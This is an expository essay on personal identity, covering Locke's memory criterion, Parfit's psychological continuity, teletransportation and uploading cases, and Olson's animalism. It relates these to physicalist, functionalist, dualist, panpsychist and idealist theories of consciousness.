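# Personal identity and theories of consciousness: what makes a person persist on physicalist, panpsychist and idealist views

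## The question of persistence and the rival theories of consciousness

Personal identity is the area of philosophy that deals with what people are and what it takes for a person to continue existing. Its central problem, the persistence question, is what makes a person at one time the same being as someone at another time. Historically, the problem often arose from thoughts about death, as in Plato's *Phaedo*. If someone in the next world resembles you, what would have to be true for that person to be you rather than someone else like you? Philosophers have pointed to memory and character, the living body, the brain, the stream of experience or the soul, and some hold that nothing makes a person persist. Which answer seems sensible depends a good deal on what one takes consciousness to be, which is also disputed.

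### One photograph, several questions

Suppose a woman of sixty points to a child in an old class photograph and says, "That's me." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives roughly this example. If she is right, what makes her that child, rather than another child in the picture or nobody in it? This is the persistence question, and people often confuse it with several related questions.

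Someone who wonders "Who am I, really?" usually wants to know which of her features define her, such as being a parent or a Catholic. Social psychologists often use "identity" in roughly this sense. Such features can change over a lifetime, and people can be wrong about having them. A woman convinced that she is Napoleon may treat being an emperor as central to who she is. Identity in this sense has no direct bearing on whether she is the same person as the child in a childhood photograph, who presumably thought of herself quite differently.

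A definition of "person" won't settle the question of persistence either. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, from whose work the modern debate descends, defined a person as a thinking being with reason that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. We could use this definition to judge whether a chimpanzee or a Martian is a person, but it wouldn't tell us what changes a person can survive, just as knowing what makes someone a student doesn't tell us whether students survive graduation.

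A sceptical friend might look for evidence of who the woman is by checking the school register or seeing whether she remembers the teacher's name. Such evidence can be good without being part of what makes her that person. A court may rightly convict a man on his fingerprints, yet he could survive losing his fingers, and somebody else could in principle have the same prints. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of a Yankees jacket, which may be enough for you to pick out your friend Larry in a crowd, though he still exists after he takes it off. The distinction is easy to lose when the evidence conflicts. Bernard Williams imagined a man, Charlie, who loses his memories and acquires accurate ones of the life of Guy Fawkes. His body is evidence that he is still Charlie, while his memories suggest that he is Fawkes. A rule for weighing this evidence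 would help a detective identify him, but it wouldn't settle what makes someone Fawkes.

The persistence question is most closely related to the question "What are we?", which Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, treats as central to the current debate. Descartes thought we were immaterial souls, Hume thought we were bundles of perceptions, and philosophers now take seriously the views that we are brains or whole organisms. Madden insists on asking what "we" are rather than what human beings are. If we turned out to be Martians in a machine that simulates human life on Earth, the nature of human beings would lose most of its interest for us. An answer to "What are we?" also limits the answers to the persistence question. If we are organisms, for example, we persist exactly as long as those organisms do.

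### What "the same" means

The word "same" can refer to two relations. Two new pennies from one mint are the same in that they are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. The penny in your pocket this morning and the penny you spend at noon are the same in that they are one coin, even if it gets scratched in between. This is numerical identity. The woman claims that she and the child in the photograph are numerically identical, meaning that they are one person, although they are not exactly alike.

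In numerical identity, everything is identical with itself, and if x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. Descriptions have to include dates for this rule to hold. The woman of sixty, like the child in the photograph, was four feet tall in the year it was taken. Identity is therefore transitive, meaning that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. Being z is true of y, so it is also true of x, because x is y. If the child in the photograph is the teenager on an old student card, and that teenager is the woman of sixty, then the child is the woman.

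Many relations that seem to connect the stages of a life fail this requirement. In a family album, each picture of her may closely resemble the next while the last looks nothing like the first, so persistence can't consist in close resemblance alone. One thing also can't be numerically identical with two, so if some relation could hold between the woman today and two separate people next year, that relation by itself can't be what makes a later person her. These two rules cause much of the trouble for particular theories.

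Philosophers want a persistence condition, which is whatever is necessary and sufficient for a thing existing now to exist at another time. A person must meet this condition to persist, and meeting it guarantees that she does.

In ordinary talk, "the same person" can mean someone whose memory and character haven't changed. If a woman loses much of her memory in an accident, or her temper changes, friends may say she is no longer the same person. They don't mean that she has ceased to exist and somebody new has replaced her. Their remark assumes that she existed before the accident and still does, since otherwise she couldn't have changed. Bertrand Russell confused continuing to exist with staying the same in character when he advised anyone discussing life after death to get clear first about the sense in which a man is "the same person as he was yesterday". A man could survive death with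 his character ruined, and an exact copy made after he was gone might have his character without being him.

It is safer to ask what makes a person at one time identical to something at another time, whether or not that thing is a person then. The more natural wording asks only about a person at one time and a person at another. It leaves out whether a person was ever an embryo or could end up in an irreversible vegetative state, because on Locke's definition neither an embryo nor a human being in that state has the mental life required to be a person.

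Some philosophers think the narrower version loses nothing, because they hold that anything that is a person could not exist without being one. They may be right, but combined with Locke's definition, their claim entails that none of us was ever an embryo, and such a large conclusion needs its own argument. For much the same reason, reflecting on the meaning of "person" may not be enough. If we are organisms, we could not learn that from the word's definition, and if there were angels, they might persist under quite different conditions.

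### The answers on offer

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a quick way to find out which answer you already lean towards. If a supernatural being wanted to bring you back after your death, what would it have to do?

On a psychological view, a later being is you because it inherits its mental life from you in the right way, including your memories, beliefs and intentions. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of this view, the best known being the memory theory. On a bodily view, you persist through the continued life of an organism or the survival of some crucial part of it, such as the brain. Most defenders of purely physical views are animalists, who hold that each of us is a human organism. On an experiential view, your experience itself has to continue, one moment of consciousness flowing into the next,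 whatever happens to your memories or your body.

On a soul-based view, a future being is you if and only if it has your soul, so you could lose your body and memories and still exist. Anticriterialists think there is no informative criterion for a person's persistence. They accept that bodily and mental continuity are good evidence of survival, but deny that either always guarantees it. One can hold this view with or without believing in souls.

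The last answer is that the being has no lasting self to bring back. In a version found in the early Buddhist Abhidharma texts, we mistake a bundle of fleeting events for a self. On such a view, it may still be useful to speak of one person living for eighty years, much as it is useful to speak of one river.

Another question is whether the survival of the very same being is what we *ought* to care about when we care about our own futures. Some philosophers think it isn't.

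### What consciousness might be

In the sense used here, a being is conscious if there is, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, something it is like to be it. Pain shows why consciousness is hard to explain. It is in one sense a complicated reaction to injury, with effects on the body, attention and behaviour that scientists can study from outside, but it also hurts. The rival theories disagree about how the hurting relates to this reaction and which of the two is basic, meaning that other facts hold because of it and not the other way round.

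Physicalists take the physical to be basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* defines physicalism as the thesis that everything is physical, or supervenes on the physical. Minds supervene on the physical if there could be no mental difference without some physical difference, just as two screens can't show different pictures if every pixel matches. Physicalists disagree about what in the physical world an experience is.

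On the identity theory, experiences are brain processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* stresses that a pain and its brain process are one event known in two ways, not two correlated events. Functionalists define mental states by what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to make a creature wince, feel anxious, believe that its body has been harmed and want the state to stop. A Martian with no neurons could be in pain if something inside it filled this role. In principle a soul could fill it too, so functionalism doesn't entail physicalism, though many physicalists are functionalists because they expect that only physical states can in fact fill it.

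Illusionists are more radical. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) denies that experiences have any irreducibly private qualities. On his account, the brain monitors its own reactions using simplified models, and these models leave us convinced that we are directly aware of such qualities. Frankish accepts that people see, hear and suffer, and compares illusionists with the biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force without denying that organisms are alive. Galen Strawson, a fierce critic, thinks illusionists keep the word "consciousness" but deny that consciousness exists.

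The standard test case for physicalism is the philosophical zombie, a creature physically identical to one of us but with no conscious experience. It winces when it stubs its toe and may talk about consciousness. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, but philosophers disagree about whether they are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* borrows an image from Saul Kripke, in which God has just created the entire physical universe. Physicalists have to say that God needs to do nothing more for there to be consciousness. If a zombie world is possible, God does have more to do, and physicalism is false.

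The best-known argument that zombies are possible is that we can conceive of them without contradiction, and whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible. Functionalists can reject the first premise. A zombie would meet every functional condition for being conscious, so on their view the description of a zombie contradicts itself. Other physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. The strength of that reply depends on how strictly "conceivable" is defined. Someone who knows little geometry can suppose that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is a fraction of whole numbers, though this is impossible. Defenders of the argument therefore need a stricter sense, in which a thing is conceivable only if no amount of reasoning could rule it out without evidence from experience.

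People persuaded by the argument can adopt one of several other views. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers recalls a saying from graduate school that one starts as a materialist (or physicalist), then becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist, and finally an idealist.

Dualists take mind and matter to be equally basic. The older form is substance dualism, which Zimmerman's *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2005) describes as the doctrine that every person has a soul, or simply is one, and that the soul is somehow responsible for the person's mental life. By a "substance" Descartes meant something that can exist by itself, so the view leaves room for life without a body. Vintiadis's *Property Dualism* describes property dualism as the view that there is one fundamental kind of thing, material substance, with two essentially different kinds of property. Property dualists hold that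 a brain has both mass and experiences, and that no list of facts about properties like mass adds up to a fact about experience. They agree with Descartes that experience is something beyond the physical, but they don't posit a soul that could outlast the brain.

Panpsychists hold that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world and is present throughout it. Chalmers describes one argument for the view: physics reveals only the structure of matter and leaves its inner nature open, so consciousness might be that nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, a panpsychist needn't think that a rock has a mind, only that its fundamental parts have some extremely simple kind of experience. Cosmopsychists start instead with the universe as a whole and attribute consciousness to it.

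Idealists hold that only the mental is basic. Chalmers defines idealism as the view that all concrete facts hold in virtue of mental facts, whereas physicalists say they hold in virtue of physical facts. George Berkeley thought that for physical things, to exist is to be perceived, but an idealist can also hold that tables and planets exist independently of our observing them and have a mental inner nature. The basic minds might belong to particles, to creatures like us, or to a single cosmic being. Idealism therefore overlaps with panpsychism, but not every panpsychist is an idealist. Someone who thinks that electrons have experiences, but that space and time are basic and not mental, is a panpsychist but not an idealist.

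Each theory of consciousness suggests candidates for the subject, the thing that has an experience. For physicalists and property dualists, the obvious candidates are organisms and brains. For substance dualists they are souls, and for panpsychists and idealists they range from particles to the cosmos. Picking a candidate doesn't settle what keeps it in existence, or whether it lasts longer than a moment. But the debates about consciousness and persistence are connected. Philosophers who deny that we are organisms must explain why the organism in your chair, which has your brain, isn't also thinking your thoughts. If they reply that organisms don't think at all, they come close to making that organism a zombie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The question is how far a theory of what has experience now also determines what makes that thing persist.

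## Memory and psychological continuity

Locke thought that you are a person because you can consider yourself as the same thing at different times. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he concluded that as far as someone's consciousness extends back to a past action or thought, "so far reaches the identity of that person".

In Locke's best-known illustration, a prince's soul, carrying its consciousness of the prince's life, enters a cobbler's body just after the cobbler's own soul has left. Locke thought everyone could see that the resulting person is the prince and is accountable only for what the prince did. Yet to everyone but himself, he would still be the same cobbler. Locke explained this by distinguishing "man" from "person". A man is a living animal of a certain shape, so the man is still the cobbler, but the person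 is the prince because the person goes with the consciousness.

The story is not an argument for souls, although in it a soul carries consciousness from one body to another. Locke had met someone who believed that his own soul had once been the soul of Socrates. Even if the man was right, Locke argued, he was not Socrates, because he was conscious of nothing that Socrates had done or thought. Having Socrates' soul would no more make him Socrates than having a few particles of Socrates' body would. Locke also saw no way to rule out consciousness passing from one soul to another, in which case two souls would make one person. He thought it more probable that each person's consciousness belongs to a single immaterial soul, but his account of persons didn't depend on this.

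Locke used "person" as a forensic term for assigning actions and their merit. He accepted the awkward result that a man who has lost part of his past beyond recovery is no longer the person who lived it. Courts do punish people for what they did while drunk and can't remember, but Locke thought this was only because the drunkard can't prove that he has no memory of it. On Judgement Day, he thought, nobody would have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

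Philosophers have drawn a memory criterion from this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that Locke may not have held it. Suppose x is a person at one time and y is something existing at another time. Then x is y if and only if x can remember, at the first time, an experience y has at the second, or y can remember, at the second time, an experience x has at the first.

### Two classic objections

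The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is beaten at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the beating. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the beating and, we can add, everything else from his boyhood. By the memory criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy. Since identity is transitive, the general is the boy. But the general can't remember anything the boy experienced, so by the same criterion he is not the boy.

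Locke accepts that forgetting can make a man a different person, but this doesn't solve the problem. He could deny that the general is the boy, but not while accepting the two identities that together entail it. The usual repair is to allow indirect memory links. On this view, the general is the boy because he remembers experiences he had at a time when he remembered the boy's.

Bishop Joseph Butler raised a different objection in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He wrote that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" that identity, just as knowing something presupposes that it is true and can't make it true. On the usual reading, his objection is that the memory criterion is circular. Many people might sincerely seem to remember fighting at Waterloo, but only someone who fought there can really remember it. We would therefore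 have to know whether a man is a certain soldier before we could say that he remembers the soldier's experiences, but the criterion was supposed to tell us what makes him that soldier. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this gives us reason to doubt that memory is an informative sufficient condition for persistence, but not that it is a necessary one.

Sydney Shoemaker answered the circularity objection in 1970 with the idea of quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience needn't have been your own. On Parfit's definition in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), you have a quasi-memory if you seem to remember having an experience, someone did have it, and your apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right kind of way. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of our own experiences.

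In Parfit's example, a woman called Jane has surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She wakes up seeming to remember Venice, where she has never been. She seems to remember lightning forking and striking both a bell tower and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul remembers this too, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude that she quasi-remembers how the lightning looked to Paul. She can establish the link between her present state and the past experience without assuming that she had the experience herself, so a theory of identity can appeal to such links without being circular. A few such links don't turn Jane into Paul, because Parfit's theory requires a great many, overlapping like the strands of a rope.

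Appealing to quasi-memory doesn't resolve another of Butler's objections, that remembering or forgetting can't change the truth about the past. Reid similarly held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, that memory lets you know you were at your graduation but doesn't make you the person who was there. A defender of the memory theory can reply that memory could make you that person without changing the past, just as a birth today makes a woman a grandmother without changing anything she did in her youth. But this reply assumes that being the same person is a relation of this kind, which Butler and Reid disputed.

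### Parfit's overlapping chains

Even with both repairs, the memory criterion can't explain how a person survives an ordinary night. You can't later recall or quasi-recall anything from a dreamless sleep, so the criterion implies that you didn't exist during it and that the sleeper in your bed was someone else. The same problem arises for some waking periods. Parfit describes a sleeping pill that leaves you awake for an hour but wipes out your memory of the second half of it. No chain of memories connects that half-hour to the person who wakes up in the morning.

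The chain could run backward as well as forward, from the lost half-hour to earlier in the evening and then to the morning. But Gustafsson (2021) points out in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* that such chains would also connect the two people who result if one person divides, though neither seems to have a reason for special concern about the other. It is better to count more than memories. You had most of your current beliefs while you were asleep, and you have them now partly because you had them then.

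Parfit accordingly starts from direct psychological connections. You have one with a past person if you remember an experience that person had, carry out an intention that person formed, or still have one of that person's beliefs, desires or other psychological features. Psychological connectedness is the holding of such connections, and it comes in degrees. There might be several thousand connections between you today and you yesterday, or just one, and Parfit thinks that one would be too few to make you the same person. He calls connectedness strong if there are at least half as many direct connections over a day as almost everyone actually has from each day to the next.

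Identity can't consist in strong connectedness, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness isn't, as Reid's example of the general shows. You may be strongly connected to yourself yesterday, and yesterday's self to the self of the day before, and so on back for twenty years, without being strongly connected to yourself twenty years ago. Parfit therefore defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness, and continuity is transitive as long as the chains don't branch.

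Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that nearly everyone has at least 1,000 direct connections over any day, so that strong connectedness takes 500. A woman always has 1,000 memories, beliefs, intentions and other features that could connect her with another time. She keeps almost all of them from one day to the next, but over each decade she loses 30 per cent and acquires as many new ones. She therefore has 700 direct connections between the ages of 20 and 30, and the same number over each of the next three decades, which is enough for strong connectedness each time. But of the 1,000 features she had at 20, only 490 last until she is 40, 343 until she is 50, and 240 until she is 60. At 60 she isn't strongly connected to herself at 20, but four overlapping links make her continuous with her younger self, and on Parfit's account they are the same person.

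If she lived for another two centuries at this rate, she would probably share nothing with her younger self yet still be the same person. This may be one reason to agree with Parfit that connectedness matters more than continuity, even though only continuity of the two could constitute identity.

Gustafsson cites Anthony Brueckner's doubt that there is anything special about half. With the invented figures, the woman would survive an illness that left her with 500 connections overnight, but not one that left her with 499. Parfit concedes that nobody can plausibly define what counts as enough, and he thinks that in some cases there is no answer to whether a later person is you. He compares this to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover the situation and the members have no view about it, there may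 be no fact about whether this is the same club, even though we know everything that happened. Parfit admits that this is hard to believe about ourselves. Most of us feel that the question "Am I about to die?" must have an answer.

### The right kind of cause

Parfit's Psychological Criterion requires psychological continuity with the right kind of cause. This continuity must also not branch, since one person can't be identical with two.

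To see why causes matter, suppose that a climber falls and loses consciousness. A companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. His apparent memory is accurate, since he did hear it, but we wouldn't say that he remembers it, because the apparent memory comes from the companion's report and not from the experience.

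The Narrow version of Parfit's criterion requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest version allows any cause. Parfit calls psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause, relation R. He argues that relation R is what matters in survival, whether or not identity also holds.

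Allowing psychological connections to have any cause creates a problem. Gustafsson imagines a philosopher whose published paper leads a reader to share many of her most fundamental beliefs. The reader's beliefs now depend causally on hers, yet no number of such connections would seem to justify her in caring about the reader's future as she cares about her own. He thinks adding intentions, preferences or abilities doesn't help, because much the same objection applies to them. He concludes that the psychological view needs something like the Narrow version, which requires a continuing brain, and so can't be purely psychological. Gustafsson is writing about what justifies concern for the future, not about identity, but a purely psychological theory of identity also has to distinguish a person's survival from her influence on others.

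### Why functionalism suits the view

Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, and many of these roles extend over time. An intention to finish a book is, roughly, a state that results from deliberation and tends to lead to a finished book. A memory is a state that an experience leaves behind and that affects what someone later thinks and says. Following these roles over time therefore involves following psychological continuity. Functionalists also allow anything with the right causes and effects to play a role, so it is natural to think that a person can persist through anything that continues these roles.

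Shoemaker argued that functionalism entails a psychological-continuity view. Roughly, he thought that causal roles tie a mental state to later states of the same subject. Your intention to stand up tends to make you stand up, but it has no such direct effect on your neighbour. A functionalist who describes what intentions do has therefore begun to describe which later states belong with them in a single mental life.

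People with other theories of consciousness can accept psychological continuity too. Parfit stresses that physicalists don't have to accept a physical criterion of identity, and Locke allowed that the thinking substance could be material or immaterial. An identity theorist, who takes pain to be a particular kind of brain process, would probably think that fewer kinds of physical system could support a person. On this view, a computer without that kind of process would feel no pain, however well its states played the role of pain. But a different brain could have the same kind of process, so identity theorists can also ask whether a person could move to a new brain.

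### Teletransporters and borrowed brains

In Parfit's teletransporter story, a scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where a replicator builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. Someone wakes up on Mars with the traveller's memories and intentions, and with the cut from his shave that morning.

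Functionalists will expect this person to be conscious and to think just as the traveller did. So will identity theorists, since the new brain is of the same kind as the old one. The traveller has arrived on Mars according to the Wide and Widest versions of Parfit's criterion, but died on Earth according to the Narrow one. Parfit doesn't think we need to choose. He compares the case to that of a blind woman whose artificial eyes give her experiences just like the ones she used to have. What she has is just as good as seeing, even if it doesn't count as seeing because it lacks the normal cause.

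In Shoemaker's brain-state transfer, a machine records the contents of your brain and copies them onto someone else's, so no new body is needed. The process wipes what each brain held before. The resulting person has the other person's brain and body but your memories, beliefs and plans. Shoemaker thinks this person would be you. Peter Unger disagrees because he thinks a person survives only if something physical continuously sustains their basic mental capacities.

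Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, explains why the transfer fails Unger's test. The machine contains information about your mental states, but it doesn't contain your capacities. It destroys those capacities and creates new ones just like them in the other brain. A functionalist might find this persuasive, because nothing plays the role of your intention to finish a book while the machine holds only a record of it. Still, a definition of intention doesn't settle whether an intention can stop existing and start again, let alone whether a person can.

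Parfit later gave the brain a larger role. In 2012 he proposed that a future person is you if they are uniquely psychologically continuous with you because they have enough of your brain. If they have neither unique continuity with you nor enough of your brain, they are not you. In every other case, on this view, the question of whether they are you has no answer. Shoemaker's transfer is one of these cases, since the recipient has your psychology without your brain.

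Olson objects to this compromise, though it looks sensible. If the machine copied your mental states onto another brain and left yours alone, you would no longer be *uniquely* continuous with your earlier self. There would then be no answer to whether you had survived, even though the procedure had done you no more harm than an MRI scan.

### Uploading

Mind uploading would replace the biological brain altogether. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two main routes. Gradual uploading replaces the brain's parts with artificial ones over time, while scan-and-copy uploading involves scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes a destructive way of scanning, in which technicians freeze the brain, analyse its structure layer by layer and build a working model from the resulting map of its connections.

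Unlike teletransportation, uploading leaves room for doubt about whether the result would be conscious. Functionalists will say it would be conscious if it reproduced the right causal roles, while identity theorists may think it would be a zombie. Even if the upload were conscious and thought just as you did, there would still be the question of whether you had survived. Chalmers gives an argument for each answer, and both resemble arguments about teletransportation.

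The pessimistic argument begins with a brain scan that does no damage. Afterwards you are still in your own body, so the upload in the computer is someone else. If the scan instead destroys your brain, the upload is just as it was in the first case, and it is hard to see how destroying your brain could turn someone else into you. So, on this argument, you don't survive a destructive scan.

The optimistic argument begins with gradual replacement. Suppose that engineers replace 1 per cent of your brain each month with circuits that do the same job, and that your consciousness carries on as before. It would be strange if you ceased to exist in any particular month. If you survive each month, then by transitivity you survive all hundred. The engineers could work faster, finishing in days or minutes, and at the limit the procedure begins to resemble scanning a brain and destroying it.

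Neither argument is conclusive. Someone who accepts Parfit's ban on branching can reject the pessimistic argument by saying that the upload is you only if your brain is gone. This view is consistent, though it makes who you are depend on what happens to someone else. The optimistic argument is vulnerable because many small changes can together destroy a thing. Two of Parfit's own examples show that gradual change can have either result. A wooden ship is still the same ship after fifty years of repairs have replaced every plank. But an artist who repaints a self-portrait until it is a portrait of his father has destroyed the self-portrait, however small his brushstrokes. To know whether gradual uploading is more like repairing the ship or repainting the portrait, we need to know what a person can survive, which is the question we began with.

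Whether one thinks a person could survive uploading therefore depends heavily on which version of psychological continuity one accepts. If the continuity can have any cause, you could survive either kind of uploading, as long as there is only one of you at the end. On a view like Unger's, you might well survive gradual uploading, since something physical sustains your capacities throughout, but not a destructive scan followed by a copy. If Gustafsson is right that a continuing brain is needed, uploading might not preserve what matters even if the upload were conscious. A functionalist about consciousness could consistently hold any of these views.

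### What functionalism leaves open

Shoemaker's argument was meant to rule out this freedom, but Olson (2002) concludes in *What does Functionalism Tell Us about Personal Identity?* that functionalism tells us "little if anything" about personal identity.

I think the gap is easiest to find in the phrase "the same subject".

An intention, defined functionally, tends to cause an action in the subject that has it, but this definition leaves open what kind of thing the subject is. In ordinary life, an organism's intentions lead to that organism's actions, so organisms seem to fit the definition as well as anything that could move between brains. The two candidates give different results only in cases like the brain-state transfer, where a functionalist has to know whether the recipient is the same subject before she can say whether your intention has had its usual effect. Butler made a similar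 complaint about memory.

Shoemaker can respond that the subject goes wherever the causal roles continue. Olson argues that, surprisingly, no organism could then have any mental properties, and a thing's mental properties would not depend only on its microscopic structure and surroundings. The organism in your chair has the same structure and surroundings as you, yet only you would have a mind. This is uncomfortable for anyone drawn to functionalism by the thought that a mind depends on how a thing's parts work together. A functionalist can avoid this result by saying that the organism itself thinks, but an organism that a scanner has destroyed on Earth doesn't wake up on Mars.

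## The living body and the brain

If the organism in your chair can think, perhaps you are that organism, as animalists hold. Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant all rejected this view. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) estimated that nine out of ten philosophers then writing about personal identity either denied that we are animals or said things that ruled it out.

Animalists hold that you are numerically identical to a certain human organism, not just closely related to it. They don't claim that all people are animals, so gods or intelligent robots could be people too. They also don't claim that all human animals are people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) explains this with Olson's comparison of "person" to "locomotor", meaning anything that can move under its own power, such as a slug or a ballistic missile. A paralysed slug is no longer a locomotor,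 but it still exists. Likewise, animalists say, a human being who permanently loses the ability to think is no longer a person in Locke's sense, but still exists.

### Staying alive

An organism constantly takes in new matter, builds it into its structure and gets rid of what it can no longer use, so it can't persist by keeping the same particles. On the usual animalist view, it persists by staying alive, so a later being is you if and only if it continues your current life processes, such as metabolism, breathing and circulation.

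This condition requires nothing psychological, so you were once a foetus with no mental life, and you could end up in an irreversible vegetative state. But you would cease to exist at death, and your corpse would be something else. Some animalists, such as David Mackie, reject that last result. They think an organism lasts as long as its parts keep roughly the organisation that makes them fit for life, so after a peaceful death you would be a corpse for a while. Mackie's version doesn't require anything psychological either.

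These verdicts match much of what people believe outside philosophy. A couple looking at an ultrasound of a twelve-week-old foetus usually think they are seeing someone who will be born and learn to talk, although no adult is psychologically continuous with a foetus of that age. When a man falls into a vegetative state, his relatives may decide that his life has lost its value, but they don't usually think that he no longer exists and that the living body in his bed is something else. Olson points out that, outside thought experiments, we always count one person for each human animal.

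### The thinking-animal argument

Olson's main argument for animalism has three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.

It follows that you are that animal. A detective might reason the same way. If a man entered the bank vault, any man who entered it stole the money, and only Snodgrass stole the money, then Snodgrass is a man.

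Anyone who thinks we are not animals has to reject one of the premises. Rejecting the first means denying that there are any organisms. A few philosophers would do this because they think nothing can survive the loss of any of its parts, in which case what looks like one organism is a rapid succession of different masses of matter. Olson also puts idealists in this group, though only those who deny that there are material things belong in it, not those who say material things have a mental inner nature. Most opponents of animalism need animals for their own theories, because they think we are parts of animals or that animals constitute us.

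Rejecting the second premise means holding that an animal with a healthy human brain, a long education and the right evolutionary history can't use that brain to think. Dogs presumably couldn't think either. Some people conclude that the reader of a philosophy text must be something other than the organism, because it sounds absurd to say that your body is reading about philosophy. Olson replies that it sounds just as absurd to say that Alice's mind weighs 120 pounds, which doesn't show that Alice has an intelligent part that weighs nothing.

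If the animal in your chair thinks but isn't you, there are two thinkers in the chair. The animal presumably has all your psychological features, so it meets Locke's definition of a person, and there are also two people in the chair. One of them, the animal, can persist without any psychological continuity. That is awkward for opponents of animalism, who usually reject it because they believe people persist by psychological continuity.

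You also couldn't know which of the two you are. Any reasoning that leads you to conclude that you are not the animal also leads the animal to conclude that it is not the animal, and the animal is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to waking up after using a duplicating machine. You step into one box, and the machine builds a perfect copy of you in an identical box. Both of you wake up convinced that you are the original, and neither has any evidence that the other lacks.

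David Lewis tried to make the problem of too many thinkers less serious by saying that for everyday purposes we count closely related beings, such as a person and her animal, as one. A woman who signs a form stating that she is the sole author of an essay needn't worry that her animal wrote it too. This may explain why nobody notices the second thinker, but it doesn't help her find out which thinker she is.

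### Unthinking animals, borrowed thoughts and the word "I"

Shoemaker rejects the second premise because he thinks a mental state must have its typical effects in the subject that has it. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, on which thought mainly depends, into another head, your mental states would have their effects there and not in the organism left behind. Shoemaker concludes that the organism never had those states and only shared its matter with you, the subject who did.

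Madden thinks this relies on too strong a version of functionalism. A plausible version requires only that a mental state *normally* has certain effects in its subject. The organism on the table had states that would ordinarily have produced the right effects in it, but extraordinary surgery prevented those effects.

Olson replies that Shoemaker's view turns human organisms into zombies. Your organism would be physically just like you and behave as you do, but feel nothing. The zombies that threaten physicalism, however, belong to a world physically like ours that contains no consciousness at all. Shoemaker's view rules out such a world, because wherever there is a normal human organism, there is also a conscious person who shares its matter. The physical facts therefore still settle the facts about consciousness, as physicalism requires. But Shoemaker has to say that whether a thing is in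 pain now depends partly on what it would take for that thing to exist later, and it is hard to see why it should.

Lynne Rudder Baker accepts that your animal thinks, but on her view it constitutes you, as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. The marble and the statue are two things made of the same matter, and each can borrow properties from the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a statue of an ogre borrows its height of three metres from the marble, and the marble borrows its ugliness from the statue. Your animal has pains, beliefs and desires in its own right, and you borrow them. You have in your own right what Baker calls the first-person perspective, the capacity to think of oneself *as* oneself. The animal only borrows this capacity from you, so it can't use "I" to refer to itself, and it can't be wrong about which of the two it is.

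This solves the problem of knowing which one you are, but only if something new comes into existence when a child starts to think about herself. Baker says it does. It seems simpler to say that the animal has learned to do something new, as it did when it learned to walk. Nobody thinks that learning to walk created a new thing that shares the child's matter.

Harold Noonan accepts that the human animal has first-person thoughts, but he denies that they are about the animal. In his view, "I" refers only to people, and only beings that persist by psychological continuity are people. When the animal sitting in your chair thinks "I am not an animal", the thought is true because it is about you, the person. You can know that you are the person because you are whatever your "I" refers to.

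Noonan's proposal needs something to make "I" refer to only one of the two thinkers who share each use of it, and Madden sees no reason why it should refer to one rather than the other. It might refer to whichever thinker best fits our beliefs about ourselves, but many of us believe both that we were once foetuses and that we would go with our transplanted brains, and neither thinker fits both beliefs. Olson adds that the proposal implies a rational, self-conscious non-person for every person, which would leave little point in caring who is a person.

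Cleeveley (2024) holds that you are an animal on one reading of "I" and a Lockean person on another. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask which of them you really are, because the question assumes that "I" has only one meaning. Cleeveley accepts, though, that there is then a sense in which at least two thinkers are sitting in your chair.

### The transplant and the remnant

People accept these uncomfortable replies mainly because of what seems to happen in a brain transplant. In the imagined case, surgeons move your cerebrum into the empty skull of another human being. Whoever wakes up has your memories and intentions and answers to your name, and most people find it obvious that this person is you. But the surgeons have only moved an organ from one organism to another, as in a liver transplant, and the first organism is still breathing on the table. If you would go with your cerebrum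 and no animal would, then you are not an animal, even if nobody ever operates on you.

Olson thinks we wrongly believe that a person goes with their transplanted brain because we mistake evidence of persistence for what makes a person persist. In real life, someone who is mentally continuous with you is always the same animal as you, so mental continuity is excellent evidence that you have survived. Parfit found this explanation weak, because someone who thought that people persist by keeping their fingerprints could equally say that the brain seems important only because people with the same brain nearly always have the same fingerprints. We test theories on the cases where they disagree, and in the transplant case animalism looks much less plausible than its rival.

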